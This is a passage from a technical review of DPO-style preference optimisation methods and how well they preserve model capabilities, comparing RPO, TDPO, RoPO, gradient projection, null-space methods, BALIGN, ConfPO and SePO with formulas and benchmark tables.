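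Keeping the chosen answers about as likely as before may not be enough to preserve a skill. In Yuan's experiment, the extra term did this, and at least 96% of the growth in the reward margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Accuracy on the five labels still fell by 30 points. Yuan does not attribute this drop to the rejected answers, because the experiment had no comparison run without the extra term.

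### Young's geometric account

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, approaches the problem through the model's internal representations. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of hidden states at a given layer. Training shifts the hidden states by a vector $\delta$, whose length cannot exceed a budget $B$ that comes from the KL penalty. With unit vectors $v$ for safety and $c$ for one capability, the gains are

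$$\Delta_S = \langle v,\delta\rangle, \qquad \Delta_C = \langle c,\delta\rangle$$

If $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$, the largest safety gain for a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

Young writes about safety, but the same geometry applies to any preference that corresponds to a direction. Let the budget be $B = 1$ and $\cos\alpha = -0.6$, so that the preference and arithmetic partly conflict. Moving along the preference direction gains 1 in preference and lowers arithmetic by 0.6. The best move that leaves arithmetic unchanged gains 0.8. Halving the budget halves all three numbers. A KL penalty thus limits the total drop in arithmetic, but the angle determines how much arithmetic the model loses for each unit of preference gained.

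Young defines the tax rate for one capability as $\tau = \langle v,c\rangle^2$, which is 0.36 in this example. Researchers could estimate it for each skill before training. But squaring removes the sign, so the rate is also 0.36 when $\cos\alpha = +0.6$, although moving along the preference direction now improves arithmetic. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a capability loss. By the paper's own definitions, the two could equally well rise together, so the rate measures how strongly safety and a capability are linked, but not whether improving one harms the other.

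The theory also predicts that only part of the tax shrinks as models grow. Some of the overlap between directions reflects a real connection between the tasks and does not shrink. The rest arises because a model packs many features into a limited number of dimensions $d$, so it shrinks as $d$ grows. For $m'$ unrelated capabilities with randomly placed directions, this part adds about $m'/d$ to the joint tax rate, or 0.012 for 50 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions. A skill whose tax rate stops falling as models grow would have a real conflict or connection with the preference.

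These results depend on assuming linear directions and small changes at a single layer. Young notes that earlier findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence for it, because other models of the trade-off would fit them too.

In this picture, a token mask changes the direction of $\delta$ because it changes which token gradients are summed in the update. The selection rules don't use the capability directions, so a mask could turn the update away from arithmetic or towards it. Avoiding a capability direction requires estimating it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by projecting gradients away from a subspace associated with capabilities. The SePO and ConfPO losses also have no counterpart to Young's budget.

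### What each method protects in principle

The table sets out what each loss restrains. A reference model counts as an implicit limit on KL divergence.

| Method | Tokens left out of the loss | Total KL divergence | Closeness to chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Implicit limit | Nothing explicit |
| SimPO | None | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit |
| SePO | 70%, fixed before training | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit |
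| ConfPO | About 60% at first, 51–55% by the end | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit |
| ConfPO with DPO's loss | Tokens above the mean probability | Implicit limit, on kept tokens only | Nothing explicit |
| Selective-DPO | 60%, updated during training | Implicit limit on kept tokens, relative to a model that may differ from the starting point | Nothing explicit |
| TI-DPO | None, but low weights reduce the direct push | Implicit limit; the released code adds a penalty along rejected answers | Triplet loss, which compares log-ratios and not the text |

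## Variants that restrain weights, likelihoods or training data

Some other DPO variants constrain things that SePO and ConfPO don't, such as the policy's drift or the likelihood of the chosen answers. Others constrain the weights or filter the training pairs. Most of the papers on these variants also compare the model's skills before and after preference training, which the SePO and ConfPO papers don't do.

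### RPO and the likelihood of chosen answers

Regularised preference optimisation (RPO), which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, introduced, adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The new term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, so the policy keeps imitating that answer while it learns to prefer it. In a toy example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the only training pair prefers A to B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, however the policy divides the rest between A and C. A policy that writes the worthless answer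 C half of the time is therefore optimal for DPO. With the SFT term, the only optimum is to write A every time.

The same reasoning explains how the SFT term counters likelihood displacement. Liu and colleagues point out that $\beta$ changes only the size of a pair's gradient in DPO, while the SFT term changes its direction. If $M$ is the reward margin, a training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a coefficient of $\beta(\sigma(-M)+\eta)$ and lowers the rejected answer's with $\beta\sigma(-M)$. With the loss as written above and $\eta = 0.005$, the value used in the main experiments, the coefficients start almost equal, at $0.505\beta$ and $0.5\beta$. Once the margin reaches 5.3, the upward coefficient is twice the downward one, because only DPO's part shrinks as the margin grows. In training runs with two 7-billion-parameter models, chosen answers stayed notably more likely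 under RPO than under DPO.

Liu and colleagues derive the SFT term from an objective that requires the policy to do well under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data. Their theorem bounds how far the resulting policy's reward can fall below that of any policy whose answers the data cover well. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs. Like the theorems for TI-DPO, this one covers only reward, not other skills.

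They did measure other skills, in a run that started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and averaged the SFT term over the chosen answer's tokens. ARC contains school science questions, and MBPP contains short Python tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC Easy | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
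| MBPP Plus | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

RPO lost nothing here, but DPO lost at most 0.3 points, so the SFT term had hardly any alignment tax to prevent. The results are better evidence that a model can learn from imitating good answers. The 4.5-point gain on GSM8K would fit that explanation.

The term doesn't limit how improbable the rejected answers become, and it doesn't apply to text outside the preference data. Yuan used this objective, with length-normalised rewards, in the experiment where one skill collapsed although the chosen answers kept their likelihood. The pretraining mixture that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT also raises the likelihood of fixed text, but that text came from the corpus on which the model had learned its skills.

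Liu and colleagues allow the SFT term to use answers other than the chosen ones, including answers written by the initial model. The term then equals a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so it would penalise drift from the initial model instead of drift from the chosen answers. Their experiments used the chosen answers.

### TDPO and the output distribution

The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference model's outputs, while the reverse divergence in the RLHF objective averages over the policy's. The difference matters when training makes one of the reference model's likely outputs rare. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and training shifts the policy to 99% and 1%. The forward divergence is then 1.61 nats and the reverse divergence 0.64. As the second token's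 probability approaches zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, but the reverse divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, add the forward divergence to DPO. They had noticed that DPO moves the policy away from the reference model much faster along rejected answers than along chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, sums the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the positions of an answer:

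$$D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The loss of the second and better version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(M - \alpha\beta\big(D(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}[D(y_w)]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $M$ is DPO's reward margin and sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the enclosed quantity as a constant. In the first version, the gradient also flowed through $D(y_w)$. Training could then reduce the loss by increasing the divergence along the chosen answer, so Zeng and colleagues blocked that path. TI-DPO's released code contains the same penalty.

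At each position, DPO's loss contains only the probability of the token that appears in the answer, while the penalty $D(y)$ covers every token in the vocabulary. When training makes a rejected token less likely, the penalty therefore also restrains where the freed probability goes, which is what goes wrong in the squeezing effect. However, it does this only after prefixes from the preference data. The penalty is also inside the same sigmoid as the margin, so its gradient fades along with the margin's once the pair is well separated under the loss.

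The penalty also doesn't cap total drift. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, divergences of 12 nats along the rejected answer and 4 along the chosen one reduce the margin by 0.4. If both are 40 nats, the penalty doesn't reduce the margin, although its gradient still pulls the policy back along the rejected answer.

Zeng and colleagues measured divergence, preference accuracy and the variety of answers, but they ran no capability benchmark, so the paper has no direct evidence that TDPO preserves capabilities. On Anthropic's HH conversation dataset, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters ranked 67.3% of test pairs correctly after TDPO and 59.4% after DPO. The entropy of its answers, a measure of variety, was 4.9 after TDPO and 3.2 after DPO. This suggests that the policy had lost fewer of its options, but it doesn't show whether the model could still do arithmetic, for example. They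 set $\alpha$ to 0.5 because values of 1 or more made the reward hard to improve in a smaller experiment on film reviews. In a later comparison in *TGDPO* (2025), TDPO scored very close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

### RoPO and the angles between neurons

A limit on outputs still lets the weights change freely inside the network. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, restrict the weights themselves. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a neuron and start from earlier work suggesting that the angles between neurons hold part of a model's knowledge. To measure how evenly the neurons spread out, they use hyperspherical energy,

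$$\mathrm{HE}(W) = \sum_{i\neq j}\big\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\big\|^{-1}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is neuron $i$ scaled to length one. The energy rises when neurons bunch together. In the first two layers of a model, SFT lowered it and DPO raised it, and DPO raised it more when $\beta$ was smaller.

Their method, RoPO, keeps DPO's loss and changes what training can adjust. Each neuron becomes

$$w_i' = m_i\,R\,\hat w_i, \qquad R^\top R = I$$

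RoPO freezes each neuron's original direction $\hat w_i$ and trains only its length $m_i$ and a single rotation $R$ shared by all neurons in the same matrix. The rotation preserves the angle between any two neurons because $\langle R\hat w_i, R\hat w_j\rangle = \langle \hat w_i,\hat w_j\rangle$. It combines two reflections, which act on all dimensions at once, with a series of small rotations that each turn two coordinates. This takes so few parameters that RoPO trains only 0.015% as many as full fine-tuning. After training, developers can merge the rotation into the weights, so the model runs at its usual speed.

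Keeping the angles fixed does not guarantee that a layer will behave as it did before. A rotated layer computes what the original would have computed from a rotated input, and a large rotation could scramble the output. If RoPO preserves a model's skills, this may be partly because it changes so little. Yang and colleagues rotate only the query and value weights in the attention layers.

For the main retention test, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the training sets of eight commonsense benchmarks. They then fine-tuned it on conversations, trained it on preference pairs, and tested it on the benchmarks again. The table shows its average accuracy alongside its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, because a method could preserve accuracy by learning nothing from the preference pairs.

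| | Commonsense average (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After commonsense fine-tuning | 85.0 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 83.8 | 11.6 |
| SimPO | 70.5 | 12.7 |
| R-DPO | 70.4 | 11.4 |
| KTO | 76.2 | 8.0 |
| DPOP | 81.4 | 9.4 |
| IPO | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| DPO with LoRA | 85.0 | 9.4 |
| RoPO | 85.4 | 13.7 |

R-DPO penalises length, KTO maximises the estimated usefulness of answers, and IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. LoRA trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The starting score is from before the model was fine-tuned on conversations, so some of each drop in score may come from that step.

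The largest losses were on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 74.2% to 44.5% with KTO, 33.6% with SimPO and 25.3% with R-DPO. Guessing would get about half right, so these models had probably stopped answering in the expected form at least some of the time. Without BoolQ, the average losses were still about 6 points for KTO, 11 for SimPO and 10 for R-DPO. SimPO's result matters for SePO and ConfPO because they build on its type of loss. Meng and colleagues had argued that a sensible training recipe is enough to limit forgetting without a reference model, but it evidently was not enough in this case.

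DPOP lost three times as much accuracy as plain DPO. This result is relevant to RPO because DPOP also adds a term that supports the chosen answers, and Liu and colleagues count it among the methods most closely related to RPO.

RoPO improved on six of the eight tests and lost 0.3 and 1.5 points on the other two. IPO and DPO with LoRA also had no average loss. Neither method fixes the angles between neurons, so the results don't show that fixing them is what prevented a loss. LoRA's result suggests that training few parameters may be enough to retain these skills. RoPO's clearer advantage is that it retained them while achieving the highest win rate in the comparison.

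A second test showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues trained the model on preference pairs about mathematics and tested it on ARC and HellaSwag. Accuracy on ARC fell from 58.9% to 57.2% with DPO and 54.1% with R-DPO, but only to 58.7% with RoPO and IPO. RoPO matched DPO on GSM8K, at 77.3%.

### Projecting gradients away from existing skills

None of these three methods uses any information about the skills it should protect. Gradient projection does. Sun and colleagues remove from each update the part that overlaps with the gradients of a few chosen skills. Their method, OGPSA, works with DPO as follows:

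1. They collect a small set of examples for each skill and compute the gradient of the model's ordinary loss on it.
2. They turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and discard any that nearly repeat an earlier one.
3. At each training step, they compute the DPO gradient $g$ and subtract its components along these vectors.
4. They update the model with the remainder.
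5. Every few steps, they recompute the skill gradients, because these change as the model changes.

The projection in the third step is

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j \langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

If the DPO gradient is $(3,4)$ and the only skill direction is $(1,0)$, the model moves along $(0,4)$. To first order, this leaves the loss on the skill examples unchanged and reduces the DPO loss faster than any other direction with that property. Sun and colleagues stress that the guarantee is local. It covers small steps and the chosen examples, not benchmark scores in general. The subtraction also removes components that would have improved the skill, since the formula applies whatever the sign of $\langle g,u_j\rangle$.

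They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety preferences and protected helpfulness and truthfulness. The table compares projection with two simpler remedies, averaging the weights from before and after training (merging) and adding 10,000 general examples to the training data. AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, and StrongReject tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

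| Score (%) | Before | DPO | DPO with projection | DPO with merging | DPO with general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 66.2 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.3 | 33.2 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 73.2 | 57.3 |

The alignment tax here was heavy, at 26 points on IFEval, and all three remedies removed most of it. General data looks best on the first three rows of the table, but it kept almost none of DPO's safety improvement on StrongReject, while projection kept 71% and merging 40%.

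On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO lowered IFEval by only 1.1 points and MMLU by 0.1, and with projection the losses were 0.9 and 0.7. DPO also halved the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting only truthfulness raised the score to 3.2%, but protecting only helpfulness raised it to just 1.9%, which shows how specific the protection is. When Sun and colleagues never recomputed the skill gradients, the score was 1.5%, so a fixed projection did not protect these facts. They recommend 100 to 200 examples per skill. With 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples, IFEval scores were 61.2%, 64.3%, 61.9% and 63.4%, which suggests that differences of two or three points in these tables can be noise.

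Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the model's internal activations in place of gradients. They run general text through the model and collect the inputs that each weight matrix $W$ receives, as the columns of a matrix $K$. A change $\Delta$ to the weights has no effect on these inputs if $\Delta K = 0$, because then

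$$(W+\Delta)K = WK$$

The changes that satisfy this condition form the null space. To find it, Niu and colleagues decompose $KK^\top$ into its eigenvectors and keep those along which the general text has almost no activation. If the columns of $\hat U$ are the kept eigenvectors, multiplying each gradient by $\hat U\hat U^\top$ restricts the update to those directions. If the change to every matrix satisfied the condition exactly, the model's output on the sampled text would stay the same. Its output on other text is preserved to the extent that the text produces similar activations. The eigenvalues are rarely zero, so they set a threshold for which eigenvectors to keep. A stricter threshold retains more capability but makes the model less safe.

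NSPO applies the projection to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and drops its KL penalty, so the results do not carry over directly to DPO. With 1,000 examples sampled from everyday instructions, mathematics and code, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score went from 75.4% before safety training to 76.4% after. Its score on MATH, a harder mathematics test, went from 27.6% to 27.1%, and its MMLU score from 63.8% to 63.6%. DPO on safety preferences lowered the three scores to 62.6%, 22.9% and 57.8%. The mathematics examples came from GSM8K's own dataset, so MATH and MMLU are better tests of whether the protection extends beyond the sample.

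The comparison with DPO mixes the effect of the projection with that of a different training algorithm, so a comparison with GRPO alone is fairer. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the model safe but clearly less capable. With the penalty, the model kept its capability but lost much of the safety. NSPO avoided both problems. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found for InstructGPT, where using a stronger KL penalty to retain skills also reduced the gains from alignment training.

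### BALIGN and the choice of preference pairs

The remaining option is to change the training data instead of the training method. BALIGN, a filter by Kim and colleagues, scores each preference pair for risk before training and keeps the pairs with the lowest scores.

The first score uses the reference margin, the gap between the average log-probabilities that the reference model gives the tokens of the two answers:

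$$\Delta p = \frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}, \qquad s_p = a\max(0,-\Delta p) + (1-a)\max(0,\Delta p)$$

If the margin is strongly positive, the model already prefers the chosen answer and has little to learn from the pair. If it is strongly negative, training has to reverse a strong preference for the rejected answer. Kim and colleagues found positive margins riskier and set $a = 0.25$ for Llama, which gives a margin of $+0.2$ a score of 0.15 and a margin of $-0.2$ a score of 0.05.

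The second score has the same form, with the difference in length $\Delta\ell = |y_w|-|y_l|$ in place of the margin:

$$s_\ell = b\max(0,-\Delta\ell) + (1-b)\max(0,\Delta\ell)$$

When the chosen and rejected answers differ greatly in length, DPO can widen the reward margin without learning anything about quality. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, raising every token's log-ratio by 0.05 widens the gap between the answers' total log-ratios by 10 nats.

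The third score measures word overlap with a collection $G$ of general-capability examples:

$$s_\tau = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}\cos\big(v(x,y_w),\,v_j\big)$$

Here $v$ is a TF-IDF vector, which counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight. BALIGN rescales the three scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them, with an adjustable weight on the third.

To test the scores separately, Kim and colleagues sorted the HH dataset by each one and divided it into five equal buckets. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each bucket and measured its average loss on MMLU, IFEval, ARC Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K. Each cell gives this retention loss and then the gain, both in percentage points. The gain is the rise in the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranks correctly.

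| Bucket | Reference margin | Word overlap | Length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.95 / 3.80 | 0.38 / 3.20 |
| 2 | 0.37 / 3.46 | 1.43 / 3.93 | 0.82 / 2.95 |
| 3 | 0.52 / 4.02 | 0.73 / 3.42 | 1.77 / 2.26 |
| 4 | 0.84 / 3.33 | 0.84 / 2.61 | 1.35 / 3.20 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 3.48 / 1.75 | 0.85 / 1.67 | 2.19 / 3.12 |

The reference margin is by far the best predictor of forgetting. Forgetting rises slowly from 0.08 to 0.84 over the first four buckets, then jumps to 3.48 in the fifth, from which the model also learns least about preferences. Dropping only that fifth of the data might therefore prevent much of the damage. Word overlap does not predict forgetting, although similar vocabulary was thought to make gradients interfere with existing skills. More overlap went with a smaller gain in preference learning instead.

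At the first training step, the policy is identical to the starting model, so SimPO's loss already contains the reference margin. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a pair with a margin of $+0.5$ gets 38% of the maximum gradient weight and one with $-0.5$ gets 82%, whereas DPO gives both 50%. SimPO, and to some extent SePO and ConfPO, therefore give less weight to risky pairs with a high reference margin and more to those with a low one.

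BALIGN kept 5% of the data in the main experiments. The next table gives retention loss and gain, as before, for the two halves of the HH dataset. One rival filter, Selective DPO (unrelated to Dong's token rule), keeps the pairs with the lowest validation loss. Another, OGS, applies the idea of gradient projection to data and keeps pairs whose gradients are perpendicular to that of a capability sample.

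| Training data | Helpfulness, Llama | Helpfulness, Qwen | Harmlessness, Llama | Harmlessness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| Lowest validation loss, 5% | 5.18 / 5.64 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
| OGS, 5% | 1.07 / 2.09 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
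| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BALIGN had the smallest loss in every column, and its gain was at least as large as that from training on all the data. But training on a random 5% of the pairs removed between half and four fifths of the loss. Training takes about 1,000 updates with all the helpfulness pairs and about 50 with 5% of them, so the policy has far less opportunity to drift. On harmlessness with Llama, BALIGN's loss was only 0.15 points below that of the random sample, and the benefit of selection was almost entirely in the gain. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the loss, though, because training on equally few pairs filtered by validation loss caused about as much forgetting as training on all of them, or more.

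When Llama was trained for helpfulness on all pairs, its GSM8K score fell from 84.9% to 76.3% and its IFEval score fell from 80.6% to 70.7%. With BALIGN, GSM8K rose slightly to 85.6% and IFEval fell less, to 78.5%. Kim and colleagues tuned the filter on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks, so it is unclear how well it protects skills those benchmarks don't cover.

The size of the alignment tax varies a lot between these studies. On average, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less than the Llama model in the DPO runs of Sun and colleagues, Niu and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues. The training recipe probably matters too. Kim and colleagues trained for three passes at a learning rate ten times that of Liu and colleagues, whose DPO model hardly lost anything. A method that seems to reduce the tax with one model and recipe may therefore have no tax to reduce with another.

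### What each method needs

| Method | Reference model during training | Sample of the skills to keep | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Yes | No | Almost none |
| TDPO | Yes | No | Both models' full next-token distributions at every position |
| RoPO | Yes | No | The rotations during training; none afterwards |
| OGPSA with DPO | Yes | 100–200 examples per skill | One extra backward pass per skill at each refresh, every five steps |
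| NSPO | No | 1,000 examples | One decomposition per weight matrix, then 5–8% more time per step than GRPO without a KL penalty |
| BALIGN with DPO | Yes | Yes, for word overlap and tuning | At most one pass of the reference model over the data, then far less training |

Gradient projection noticeably lengthens training. In Sun and colleagues' SFT runs, it increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes and processed almost six times as much text.

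Needing a sample also means that developers have to know in advance which skills they want to keep, and the SimpleQA results suggest that a skill without its own examples gets little protection. RPO, TDPO and RoPO don't require developers to choose skills, but for the same reason they can't target a particular skill for protection.

Several of these restraints could be combined with a token mask. BALIGN's filter works before training starts, and gradient projection accepts the gradient of any loss. SePO and ConfPO mask out some correct tokens, so their losses don't directly raise the probability of those tokens. RPO's extra term would do this if it were applied to the whole chosen answer.

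## Results on preference benchmarks

The evidence for ConfPO and SePO comes almost entirely from comparisons judged by a language model. Neither paper reports scores on MMLU, GSM8K or HumanEval. The comparisons can show whether training on selected tokens improves answers in the judge's view, and a few also give indirect evidence about whether the model retains its existing capabilities.

### ConfPO against SimPO

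Yoon and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base and an instruct version. The base versions had already been fine-tuned to imitate the UltraChat-200K conversations, and they then trained on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. The instruct versions trained on pairs of answers to UltraFeedback prompts, which the reward model PairRM had scored. Each table cell gives SimPO's result and then ConfPO's. The first three result columns are for AlpacaEval 2, with answer length in characters.

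| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 27.1 / 28.9 | 23.4 / 26.7 | 1,996 / 2,021 | 13.8 / 16.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 37.0 / 39.1 | 37.3 / 38.4 | 2,023 / 1,981 | 21.0 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | 27.0 / 28.3 | 25.7 / 32.7 | 1,901 / 2,885 | 21.1 / 23.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 48.8 / 49.1 | 44.4 / 45.0 | 1,795 / 1,817 | 32.6 / 32.8 |

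ConfPO's win rate was higher in all twelve comparisons, but the margins are small. The length-controlled gains are 1.8, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.3 points, while each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, roughly the sampling error expected from 805 questions. If the two methods' errors were independent, the difference between their win rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, more than any of the four gains. Both methods answered the same questions, so the errors partly cancel and the real uncertainty is probably smaller. A question-by-question comparison would show how much smaller, but the paper doesn't include one. The standard deviations also leave out variation between training runs.

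ConfPO's largest gain over SimPO, on Llama-3-Base, is mostly due to longer answers. Its raw win rate was 7 points higher, but its answers were 52% longer, and controlling for length reduced the gap to 1.3 points. On the other three models, the two methods produced answers of similar length.

ConfPO also had an advantage in tuning. Yoon and colleagues searched three values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for ConfPO but retrained SimPO with the settings from its original paper. They chose the mean probability as ConfPO's threshold because it did best on AlpacaEval 2, which they also used to report its gains. The alternatives they tried, a fixed threshold of 0.6 and the geometric mean, also beat SimPO, though the geometric mean did so by only 0.1 points on Mistral-Base.

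The ConfPO abstract describes the method as consistently better than methods that train on all tokens. On Arena-Hard, however, two older methods scored slightly higher than ConfPO: CPO on Mistral-Instruct (22.6%) and R-DPO on Llama-3-Instruct (33.1%).

Some of the 95% intervals reported for Arena-Hard are also wrong. The appendix lists the same interval, 15.1% to 18.0%, and the same average answer length for ConfPO on all four models. That interval can't be right for Llama-3-Instruct, where ConfPO scored 32.8%. SimPO's row for Mistral-Base has the same interval and length, but its win rate of 13.8% is outside the interval. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO's 21.1% is also outside its listed interval of 21.6% to 25.4%. SimPO's intervals may therefore come from another evaluation, perhaps the one in the original SimPO paper. If so, their midpoints suggest that SimPO scored about 16.6% on Mistral-Base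 and 23.5% on Llama-3-Base in that evaluation, very close to ConfPO's 16.9% and 23.8%. ConfPO's Arena-Hard gains on the base models could then come mostly from comparing it with a poorly retrained SimPO.

Token selection helped more when Yoon and colleagues applied it to DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1% to 23.3% on Mistral-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% on Llama-3-Base, above the main version's 28.3%. These gains are well above the sampling error. However, the DPO models were public checkpoints from the SimPO project, so differences in training and tuning may account for part of the improvement.

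### Does it matter which tokens ConfPO keeps?

Two controls support the confidence rule better than the comparison with SimPO does. In one, Yoon and colleagues trained on the same share of tokens as ConfPO but chose them at random. The length-controlled win rate fell to 23.3% on Mistral-Base and 24.0% on Llama-3-Base, which is 3 to 4 points below SimPO and 4 to 6 points below ConfPO. Training on fewer tokens therefore doesn't by itself explain ConfPO's results.

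The size of the drop is a little surprising, because the average over a random sample of tokens equals SimPO's average in expectation, so a random mask should mainly add noise. The target margin could also have contributed, since ConfPO's best margins suit averages over improbable tokens. The paper doesn't specify which $\beta$ and $\gamma$ the random version used.

In the other control, Yoon and colleagues used SimPO's loss to train separate models on all tokens, only the low-confidence tokens and only the high-confidence tokens. All three models learned to rank the training pairs with high accuracy, as measured on the tokens they trained on. But training on only high-confidence tokens did not improve win rate and sometimes lowered it, while training on only low-confidence tokens produced a higher win rate than training on all tokens. Yoon and colleagues conclude that high-confidence tokens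 carry little information about preferences and can interfere with learning from the rest. Another possible explanation is that high-confidence tokens have smaller gradients, so the model trained on them may have changed less at the same learning rate. This would explain the lack of improvement, but not a drop in win rate.

### SePO on Pythia and LLaMA models

Yang and colleagues tested SePO on five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters and compared it with DPO, IPO, SimPO and RRHF, which combines a ranking loss with imitation of the chosen answer. GPT-4o judged all the answers, so the scores aren't comparable with ConfPO's. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent. The middle column shows the best rival score on each benchmark, so the two scores in a cell may come from different methods.

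| Policy | Before | Best of the four rivals | SePO, 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 1.3 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.6 / 4.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8 / 2.3 | 5.8 / 5.7 | 7.1 / 6.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0 / 4.2 | 12.8 / 10.2 | 14.3 / 10.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 5.4 / 4.6 | 13.6 / 9.6 | 14.4 / 10.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 8.4 / 12.0 | 16.4 / 14.7 | 17.5 / 15.5 |

SePO came first in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The paper gives no standard deviations, but a win rate of 14% over 805 questions has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. As with ConfPO, the consistency of the results is more convincing than any single gain. However, SimPO had a higher raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate than SePO on TinyLLaMA and LLaMA2-Chat-7B.

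Another experiment casts doubt on whether the mask produces these gains. Yang and colleagues tested 25 combinations of the share of tokens kept in chosen and rejected answers, with each share ranging from 10% to 90%. For LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.4% when 10% of tokens were kept in both answers to 14.8% at 50%, then stayed around 14.7% at higher shares. At those higher shares, SePO's loss is close to SimPO's without a target margin, yet SePO scored about a point more than SimPO's 13.6%. On this model, SePO's advantage over SimPO must come largely from something other than the mask, such as the missing margin or the choice of settings. The results support the claim that most of the learning signal is in a minority of tokens, but they don't show that the other tokens do harm.

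The rejected answers are a partial exception. For TinyLLaMA, Yang and colleagues raised the share of the rejected answer used in training from 10% to 90% at each of five fixed shares of the chosen answer, and performance fell in four of the five cases. They argue that the larger share includes good tokens, and that making these less likely does more harm than making irrelevant tokens in a chosen answer more likely. This fits the argument that a mask's direct benefit is to spare the correct parts of rejected answers.

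### What a poor oracle does

SePO depends heavily on the quality of the oracle model. With an oracle trained on 70% of UltraFeedback, LLaMA2-Chat-7B still reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.7%, about the same as SimPO, but results deteriorated quickly with less data. TinyLLaMA ended up worse than before preference training when its oracle was trained on less than 40% of the pairs, as did the 7-billion-parameter model below 50% and the 13-billion one below 70%. These results are averages over three random subsets, so a single unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain them.

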